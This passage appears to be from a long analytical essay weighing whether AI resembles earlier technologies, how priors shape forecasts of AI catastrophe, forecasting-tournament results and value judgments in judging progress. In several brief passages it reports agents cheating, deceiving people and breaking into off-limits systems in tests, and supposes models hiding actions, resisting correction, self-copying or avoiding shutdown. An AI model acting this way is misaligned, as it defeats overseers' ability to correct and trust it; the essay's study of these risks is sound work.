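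*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the pace of adoption, but argues that the pace "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted." It also disputes their claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov long maintained that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone, but according to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. That explanation fits mathematics poorly, because AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve despite having decades to work on them.

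Slow adoption makes sudden mass unemployment less likely and gives regulators longer to respond to ordinary harms. It has less bearing on catastrophe, because a technology can be dangerous before it is widely adopted. Live wires could already kill people during the 40 years that electricity took to transform factories.

### Four features that should matter

Classifying AI as a technology or as a new species helps predict its effects only if AI shares the features that produced the good or bad results in that class. Four features seem especially relevant: whether the technology or species pursues goals, how fast it spreads, whether people can recover from its failures, and who can stop it.

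| | Pursues goals | Spreads | Recovery from failure | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | Over decades | Usually possible | Owners and governments |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Slowly, to few countries | Doubtful after a large war | A few governments |
| A more capable species | Yes | Over many generations | Impossible for species that die out | Rarely the species it displaces |
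| AI agents in 2026 | Yes, within tasks people set | Within months | Usually possible so far | Developers, except for copies they have given away |

Electricity has no goals, so engineers who make it safe don't have to worry that it will work around their precautions. By 2026, developers were running AI models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In tests, some agents have cheated, deceived people or broken into off-limits systems to finish a task. This makes AI different from earlier machines, but not equivalent to a new species. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and reproduce, while developers choose what to train an AI to do and can retrain it. Freitas-Groff notes that this difference is a reason to think the figures from animals may be too high for AI.

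Attackers can start using AI faster than hospitals can. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without slow organizational change. They still expect defenders to cope, because software companies have long used automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match, and because defenders can examine their own systems more closely than an attacker can. But they expect a rough transition and warn that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. The internet went through a similar period, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

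The harms that AI agents have caused so far have mostly been recoverable. That might continue because people withdraw tools that fail at small jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue with their example of a paperclip robot. Their argument works well for incompetent systems, and for any system that behaves the same way in small jobs as in large ones. But small jobs would not expose a system that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction, and tests might not either, as Apollo Research's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests.

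Who can stop an AI depends on where it runs. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. They also point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They use this to argue that governments should strengthen defences instead of restricting models. If they are right, people also have fewer ways to stop AI than they had to stop nuclear weapons, which makes the comparison with earlier technologies less comforting.

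Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations. A reactor accident mainly harms the country that allowed it, so governments have a reason to be careful. The comparison works for an AI that makes mistakes in a hospital or a bank, but much less well for one that copies itself across borders.

The AI agents of 2026 resemble electricity in that people can usually still correct their failures, but unlike electricity, they pursue goals and their copies can spread faster. They have much less in common with a species that displaced its rivals, because they mostly depend on people for computers, electricity and instructions. Whether more advanced AI would resemble such a species depends mainly on whether people could still correct it, and no earlier technology or species that displaced its rivals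 shows whether they could.

### Can anyone test the choice?

Grouping AI with earlier technologies implies a causal hypothesis that whatever produced their results is also at work in AI. Parts of this hypothesis are testable. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests three tests. AI would be continuing the path of steam engines, electricity and computing as long as simple trends still predict its performance, scarce computing power, energy and data limit it, and workplaces, schools and laws adapt within years.

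The test of adaptation is useful for judging social harms, but the other two are poor tests for catastrophe. Performance could follow a smooth trend to a system that nobody can control. The AI Futures Project compares this to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though its slopes have no sudden jumps. Scarcity isn't much protection either, since enriched uranium is scarce and nuclear weapons are still dangerous.

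Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions are already false or soon will be. AI has outperformed skilled people at persuasion in experiments, including at raising money for charity. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position but don't quite refute it, because the two had noted that people often give to charity willingly.

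More informative tests would measure the features that distinguish electricity from a new species. Researchers could track whether agents break rules more or less often as they become more capable, and whether retraining removes the behaviour or only hides it. If agents became both more capable and easier to correct, that would support treating AI as a normal technology. The record of known incidents is only a partial guide because it omits anything agents did unnoticed.

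Until such tests settle the matter, people can give each class a weight and average the results instead of choosing one. Someone who gives 99% to Freitas-Groff's known extinction threats and 1% to the species class gets a risk of about 0.07%, which is 13 times the figure for known threats alone. Giving 10% to the species class raises the risk to about 0.7%. A small doubt about the reassuring class can therefore account for nearly all of the estimate. That makes alarming comparisons worth examining carefully, but because anyone can invent a class in which everyone dies, each comparison also needs a causal argument.

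While it is unclear whether advanced AI belongs with earlier technologies, people's values affect what they do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" partly as a prescription, and one of their reasons is that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One person could accept that principle but think their forecast too confident, while another could accept the forecast and still want stricter limits because they care more about avoiding a permanent loss than about the freedom to release a model. Evidence about AI agents could bring the two closer on the forecast without changing how either weighs freedom against safety.

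## How much does the optimistic prior move estimates of AI catastrophe?

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree on every known fact about AI but draw different lessons from history. The optimist starts with a 0.1% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, because so many earlier inventions didn't cause one. The pessimist starts at 5%, because AI may have more in common with a new species than with earlier inventions. Researchers then catch an AI model hiding its actions from its developers, and both judge this discovery ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

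That factor of ten is a likelihood ratio. Bayes's rule takes its simplest form with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The optimist's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The pessimist's odds rise from 5:95 to 50:95, or about 34%. More discoveries of the same strength would raise both probabilities further.

| Discoveries | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
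| None | 0.1% | 5% |
| One | 1% | 34% |
| Two | 9% | 84% |
| Three | 50% | 98% |

Neither person has made a mistake, but the gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 33 after one discovery and 75 after two before it begins to shrink. The table's figures hold only if the discoveries are independent. Three reports of similar behaviour in similar models would change both people's estimates much less.

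### Counting the same history twice

The optimistic prior can also affect how much proof a person demands. An optimist might say that people have always had persuasive arguments for doom, so one more means little. That is a fair reason to use a smaller likelihood ratio, because an argument that people would make whether or not disaster was coming is weak evidence of disaster. If the ratio is 2 instead of 10, the optimist's estimate rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

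It is a mistake to use the same failed warnings to justify both a low prior and a low likelihood ratio. Past inventions are evidence about the prior, while past warnings are evidence about how much a new warning should count. Someone who lowers the prior to 0.1% because past warnings failed, then cuts the ratio from 10 to 2 for the same reason, gets a probability of catastrophe of about 0.2% instead of 1%. Failed predictions are also a better reason to distrust a new prediction than to distrust a laboratory result.

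Optimists may also assume that society will respond in time. They can split the risk into the chance that AI becomes dangerous and the chance that people then fail to stop it. If the first is 20% and the second is 5%, the risk is 1%. History can help justify the 5%, since people have corrected many harms. But the record of inventions that haven't caused extinction already includes those corrections. CFCs count as a case without catastrophe partly because governments banned them. An optimist who takes a 0.1% risk from that record and multiplies it by 5% to get 0.005% is counting society's response twice.

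Pessimists can make the same error. Someone might start with a 5% estimate because more intelligent species have often displaced others, then hear the argument that a more intelligent AI could outwit people. Treating that argument as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten would raise the estimate to 34%, even though the argument restates the reason for the original 5%.

### The 2022 tournament

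Forecasters seldom write down a prior and a likelihood ratio, so researchers have to infer both from the forecasters' estimates and reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has collected much of the relevant evidence. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages and wrote down their reasons.

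Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought about other people's views, but it can't show whose forecasts are right.

Rose Hadshar, who reported the AI results with the institute, puts the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The organisers counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

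The superforecasters considered more than the fact that humans have never gone extinct. They estimated that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons and about 90 times as likely as extinction from natural causes. Some of their reasons came from history, such as the poor record of earlier predictions about advanced AI. Others concerned the difficulty of killing everyone, including the millions of people who live in very remote places. Some expected governments to regulate AI well enough to reduce the danger. Forecasters who gave higher estimates replied that AI had recently progressed faster than predicted and that safety research was not keeping up.

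Much of the gap between the groups seems to have come from disagreement about when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that it would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians under this assumption were 3% and 7%. The experts' median for 2100 fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, and for 2200 it was little more than twice as high. The comparison is rough because the later questions defined extinction less precisely. Still, many superforecasters apparently gave low estimates because they doubted that AGI would arrive soon, and that doubt has little to do with optimism about technology.

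*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully sifting the evidence, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, though not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

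Part of the stalemate needs no such explanation, since the optimist and pessimist in the example disagreed despite seeing the same evidence. But Bayesians should also treat the opinions of other careful people as evidence, and the participants hardly did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. This is perhaps the tournament's best evidence that something like a general prior influenced the forecasts, because facts about AI can't explain why someone would also be more worried about biological risks. But that prior may not have been optimism about technology, since some people may give low probabilities to any dramatic event.

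The makeup of the groups may also have affected their estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had probably heard the case for AI risk from people who believed it. Experts chosen another way might have given a lower median estimate.

### Which short-range forecasts came true?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of the tournament's 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of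 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

These results favour the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes came from the same unexpectedly fast progress, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

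On other subjects, expecting little change worked well. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Base rates are hard to beat on such questions, which gives some support to the sceptics' general method, although it worked badly for them on AI.

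Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore do not yet show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but they weaken any low estimate that relied on AI progressing slowly.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

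The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

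The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public. One cited a better understanding of a base rate, namely how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

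Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled a large and prosperous human population would not qualify. Both groups might have given higher figures under a broader definition.

The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Some of them thought base rates were of little use for something as new as advanced AI. One argued that the conflict between reference classes should at least "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". That seems equally right for starting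 points of 90% and 0.1%.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they also disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it was the claim that people would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent than themselves. The principle can't settle the dispute, because people have to decide which claim is extraordinary before they can apply it.

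One worried participant said the same difference affected how people calculated the risk. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while worried participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 97% chance. Much of the answer depends on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default, even though a list of steps looks like a detailed analysis of AI.

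Many sceptics also expected society to respond well if AI showed early signs of harming people. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how their estimates would change if, by 2030, AIs had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The median sceptic would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%. The worried group's median fell from 28.4% to 17% when its members considered this question at length, perhaps because some thought such disasters would force governments to act. Their answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median is a poor summary of the group's views.

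The most useful question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If so, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about ten, almost the same as in the optimist's first step in the example. This is strong evidence, but the estimate would reach only 1% because it started so low. The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would close, on average, only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between their estimates.

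The two groups also disagreed about how much particular evidence should count, so different priors don't explain the whole disagreement. If most careful thinkers on the subject came to accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' estimates would not change.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40% chance. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and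 the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

Somebody who sees a 30% chance of such outcomes is not assuming that technology turns out well. The sceptics' low estimates for this century seem to come more from assuming that big changes take a long time. Slow change would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

The researchers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find those who were worried about AI. The participants also forecast events much further ahead than any on which forecasters have proved their skill, and the researchers discarded 13 logically inconsistent answers. The participants' reasons are better evidence about how people argue than their median forecasts are about the true risk.

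### The 2025 and 2026 panels

The institute has since set up a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who regularly answer new questions. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them to compare AI's likely importance by 2040 with that of past technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts in 2026 gave on average a 35% chance that AI would be a technology of the century, like electricity. They gave 24% to a technology of the millennium, like farming, and 11% to something on the scale of the rise of humans.

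Both groups had moved towards the larger comparisons since 2025, superforecasters further than experts. This suggests that people revise their reference class as AI progresses. The scale measures importance, though, and an important technology may do good or harm. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

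Experts were hopeful about AI's overall effect but still expected disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The same experts considered both scenarios, presumably with the same general views about technology, so changing only the assumed speed of progress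 multiplied the median by five.

The panellists' reasons concerned society's ability to respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would persuade governments to impose protections before a catastrophe on that scale. Anyone who relies on past corrections therefore needs an estimate of how fast AI will progress, and the history of slower technologies can't provide one.

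| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
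| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

The differences in outcome matter because humanity could usually recover from a disaster that killed 10% of people. Respondents also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examined the answers of the 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Their mean estimate was 16.2%, more than three times their median, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

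Kauk also put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Anyone who had already considered those surveys would be counting them twice if they treated the models' agreement as further evidence.

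### Koçak, Puranam and Truong's podcast study

If the optimistic prior drives disagreement about AI, it should show up when people explain their views aloud. In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the sources of such disagreement in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026.

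Language models did most of the analysis, first summarising what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then breaking the summaries into conclusions and their premises. They labelled each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition, and added premises that a speaker seemed to take for granted. At each stage two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and produced a final version.

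The researchers paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. In those pairs, the models searched for premises that could not both be true and labeled a disagreement a root if settling the others would not remove it.

| Type of disagreement | Share of roots | Share expected from the premises used |
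|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The last column shows how often each type would have appeared if every kind of premise were equally likely to cause disagreement. Speakers used many factual premises but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed more often about causes and predictions. Most of the remaining roots were about definitions.

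The most relevant comparison for the optimistic prior is between LeCun, who trusts in countermeasures, and Yampolskiy, who expects no second chance. The models found three root disagreements between them: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks from which nobody can recover.

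The models labelled that third disagreement factual, but the two men don't need to dispute any fact about the past. They disagree about whether the process that produced earlier countermeasures would work in a new case, which is at least partly a causal question. Disputes about the relevance of history could therefore appear under several of the study's labels, so no single percentage measures the optimistic prior's influence.

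History seems to matter more in the debate about jobs than in the one about existential risk. Optimists about jobs often argued from precedent, for instance that new jobs had made up for lost ones. The main optimistic arguments about existential risk included claims about AI itself, such as that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon and that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. An optimistic prior could still have influenced these arguments, since people may find reassuring claims easier to believe, but the study can't detect that.

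The guests are also an unusual sample. One host chose them and the questions, and many are technologists with a public position to defend. The study covers the reasons they gave, which may not be why they hold their views. Most of the pairs never debated each other, and they might have found more agreement if they had. The 9,182 pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, but the margins of error account for this.

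The coding is harder to judge. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found no invented content and had no reservations about 196. That is good evidence that the models reported the arguments accurately, but weaker evidence that they labelled disagreements and identified their roots correctly. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the models had to infer, and speakers left value judgments unstated more often than any other kind of premise. The study may therefore understate how much values matter, though the 2023 collaboration also traced most of the disagreement to forecasts and ways of reasoning.

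### Separating the prior from the evidence

None of these studies varied the optimistic prior while keeping everything else the same, so none measures its effect. Comparing final estimates can't isolate that effect either. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters estimated a 1% risk and the experts 6%, both within the 0.6% to 6.3% range that Freitas-Groff got by counting threatening inventions. The two groups could have reached their estimates from history alone, or from the same prior and different views of the evidence about AI.

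An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to read about technologies that turned out well and others to read about well-founded warnings that people ignored, then give everyone the same material on AI. They could also ask each forecaster for a prior probability of catastrophe from an unnamed new technology and a likelihood ratio for each fact about AI. If the forecaster's final estimate were much lower or higher than those answers implied, the forecaster might be counting something twice.

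In such an experiment, the way the question is presented could easily outweigh the influence of a few pages of history. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers gave other examples of probabilities and asked for odds instead of a percentage. That is a 750,000-fold change without any new information about technology or AI.

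People with very different estimates of a risk can still have the same priorities. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several existential risks. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. A precaution worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1% makes sense at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The two groups would disagree about a more expensive precaution that is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 1%.

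## Which parts of "turned out well" are value judgments?

Measuring how often technology turned out well requires both historical records and value judgments. Someone has to decide whose welfare counts, over what period, and how to weigh gains against losses. Different answers can make the same invention a success or a failure, even when people agree on what happened. Deciding whether a precaution is worth its drawbacks similarly requires a standard of what is good as well as a forecast.

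### Three inventions counted differently

In 1793 Eli Whitney built a cotton gin, a machine that pulled the seeds out of short-fibred cotton. A worker could clean about a pound of this cotton a day by hand, and about 50 pounds with the gin. Cotton cloth became cheap enough for millions of people in Europe and America to own several changes of clothes. But enslaved people grew most American cotton. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and slaveholders moved roughly a million enslaved people to new cotton land in the Deep South, often splitting up families.

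The cotton gin was a success if only the people who bought cloth count. If enslaved people count equally, a historian has to decide how much cheap cloth could make up for a life in slavery, and many people would say no amount could. Some of the dispute is factual, since slavery existed before the gin and nobody knows how long it would have lasted without it. But the choice of period is a value judgment too. Machines now pick most American cotton, so someone who looks only at the present would find that the gin does almost nothing but good.

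Industrial farming has made meat much cheaper. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and reported in 2014 that the newer birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Farmers now kill over 70 billion chickens a year, or about nine for every person on Earth. If each lives for about six weeks, that is roughly one year of chicken life per person per year. Someone who counts only people would probably call cheap chicken a success, but someone who also counts chickens has to weigh the harm of that year in a crowded shed against the benefit to one person of a year of cheap meat. Biologists can study how much chickens suffer, but how much that suffering should matter is a value judgment.

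Coal, oil and gas powered much of the growth in incomes since 1800, but some of the carbon dioxide they release will stay in the air for thousands of years. Whether fossil fuels turned out well therefore depends on how much weight we give later generations. Economists usually apply a discount rate, which reduces the value of a gain or loss for each year it lies in the future. At 1% a year, $1 trillion of damage in 200 years counts as $137 billion today. At 3% it counts as $2.7 billion, and at 5% as $58 million. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide at $120 with a discount rate of about 2.5%, $190 with about 2%, and $340 with about 1.5%.

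Part of a discount rate is a forecast of how rich later generations will be, since losing a dollar hurts richer people less. The rest is a judgment about whether people's welfare matters less because they will live later. Someone who thinks future people's welfare matters just as much could still call fossil fuels a success, because later generations will also inherit the medicine and wealth that cheap energy helped to produce.

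| Technology | Who counts if it is a success | Who counts if it may be a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton gin | People who bought cloth | Everyone at the time, including enslaved people |
| Industrial farming | People | People and farmed animals |
| Fossil fuels | People up to now | People up to now and for centuries to come |

The base rate of success among these three could be 100% or zero, but they are unusually sensitive cases. Anaesthetics and vaccines do well on almost any way of counting, and cigarettes do badly. Suppose that out of 100 inventions, 70 were good by nearly everyone's values, 10 were bad by nearly everyone's, and 20 depended on who counts. The base rate could then be anything from 70% to 90%. An optimist who says 90% and a critic who says 70% might agree on all the historical facts.

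With AI, people may disagree even more about who counts. Deutsch thinks a machine with general intelligence would be a person. If he is right, a future that goes well for humans could still go badly overall.

### Danaher's values critique

Danaher uses the term "values critique" for the objection that optimists measure progress by values other people don't share. For example, a critic might prefer a simple life to a rich one. The same dispute arises over future technology. Some enthusiasts hope to extend human life and increase intelligence. Critics reply that very long lives might become boring, greater intelligence might bring more anxiety, and society might split into two tiers if only some people could afford the improvements.

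Optimists can reply with a strategy Danaher names "pluralistic overwhelm". They choose a long list of values and argue that life has improved on all of them, as Pinker does with health, wealth, education and much else. If every item on the list improved, it doesn't matter how much weight each one gets. In symbols, let the change in overall welfare be

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ,

where each Δ is the change in one measure and each w is the weight someone gives it. If no Δ is negative, the total can't be negative either, whatever the weights, as long as nobody gives a negative weight to something like health.

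This reply works well against many critics of modern life. Half of all children once died before adulthood, and hardly anyone who wants a simpler life would accept that death rate. Someone who cares about health but not income, or about income but not health, still has to accept that the past two centuries brought a large improvement.

The reply fails once a single measure gets worse. Suppose health improves by 30 points, income by 40 and education by 20, while wildlife declines by 50. With equal weights, the total is a gain of 40, but tripling the weight on wildlife turns it into a loss of 60. Danaher thinks a successful list would force the critic either to accept optimism or to deny that anything has value. But a critic could instead value something that isn't on the list, such as the welfare of chickens, which a list of human welfare measures would leave out however many it included.

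National averages also don't show who gained and who lost. Average income in the United States could rise while enslaved people were worse off, and the optimist's list of improvements would include only the rise. Such a list doesn't rule out a later catastrophe either.

Danaher also considers the treadmill critique, which says that people get used to each improvement and soon want more, so progress never satisfies them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used this argument against the most hopeful forecasts about technology and happiness. Danaher replies that it applies mainly to feelings of satisfaction. Someone who lives to 150 may get used to a long life, but has still lived longer than someone who dies at 70. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust survival figures more than happiness surveys when judging whether technology has helped.

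### Ord's argument about the end of humanity

*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, identifies a gap in the usual case for faster progress. In the paper, published by the research institute Forethought, Ord imagines moving everything forward by one year, including science, wealth, institutions and moral attitudes. If life keeps getting better, each later year will then be better than it would have been. Economists usually stop there and conclude that faster progress is good.

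But humanity will not last forever, so it matters what happens at the end. Suppose that quality of life is 10 this year and rises by 1 each year, and that humanity has five years left. The total is 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 60. There are two simple ways in which a one-year advance could change this:

- An asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, whatever people do. The total becomes 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 + 15 = 65, because people skip a year worth 10 and gain one worth 15.
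- Progress itself brings the end, for instance through a weapon that destroys everyone soon after its invention. People now invent the weapon a year sooner, so the total is 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 50. They skip a year worth 10 and gain nothing.

In both cases, each of the first four years is better than it would have been without the advance. A historian writing in the fourth year would find the same improvements either way, so they could not tell whether faster progress had been a good idea. Ord therefore says that all the historical evidence about living standards could be irrelevant. He still calls himself "a natural optimist and an advocate for progress".

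If p is the chance that the end date doesn't depend on progress, the expected gain from a one-year advance is

p × (quality of the final year) − (quality of this year).

In the example, the advance is worthwhile if p is above 10/15, or about 67%. If life in the final year were ten times as good as now, a p of just over 10% would be enough. So an optimist who expects a wonderful future can accept a high chance that progress will bring the end forward and still favour going faster. The question of who counts matters here too. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals makes the present worse than nothing would assign this year a negative value and prefer to skip it.

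One objection is that people may reasonably care more about good things that come soon. With a high enough discount rate, faster progress is worthwhile even if it shortens the future. Ord accepts the arithmetic, but he thinks few advocates of progress would want to base their case on impatience, which he compares to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

Progress might also make the future longer, by giving people the means to deflect asteroids or survive volcanic eruptions. Ord answers that the risk from natural dangers is already small, while progress seems to have created larger risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a stronger version of the objection in a 2020 paper, arguing that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth may get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Suppose the period would last 50 years with a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, a total risk of 9.5%. If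 faster growth halved the period but raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total would fall to 7.2%. If the yearly risk rose to 0.5%, the total would be 11.8%. Faster growth reduces the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk, and nobody has measured either effect for AI.

A more practical objection is that governments and companies speed up particular technologies, such as vaccines or computer chips, rather than everything at once. Ord agrees, and says that speeding up some kinds of progress could be very good even if speeding up all of them would be bad. The remaining kinds must then be worse than average. This supports something like Buterin's programme of developing defences first, but gives little support to accelerating technology in general.

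### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Ord's argument is about how much the future is worth. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. (He is not the Jones who worked with Summers on the returns to research.) In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g each year, but each year of using it also brings a chance δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

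δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and the right side is the extra growth.

For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. He supposes AI would raise growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average. If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so it makes sense to start using the AI. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 12%, and people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

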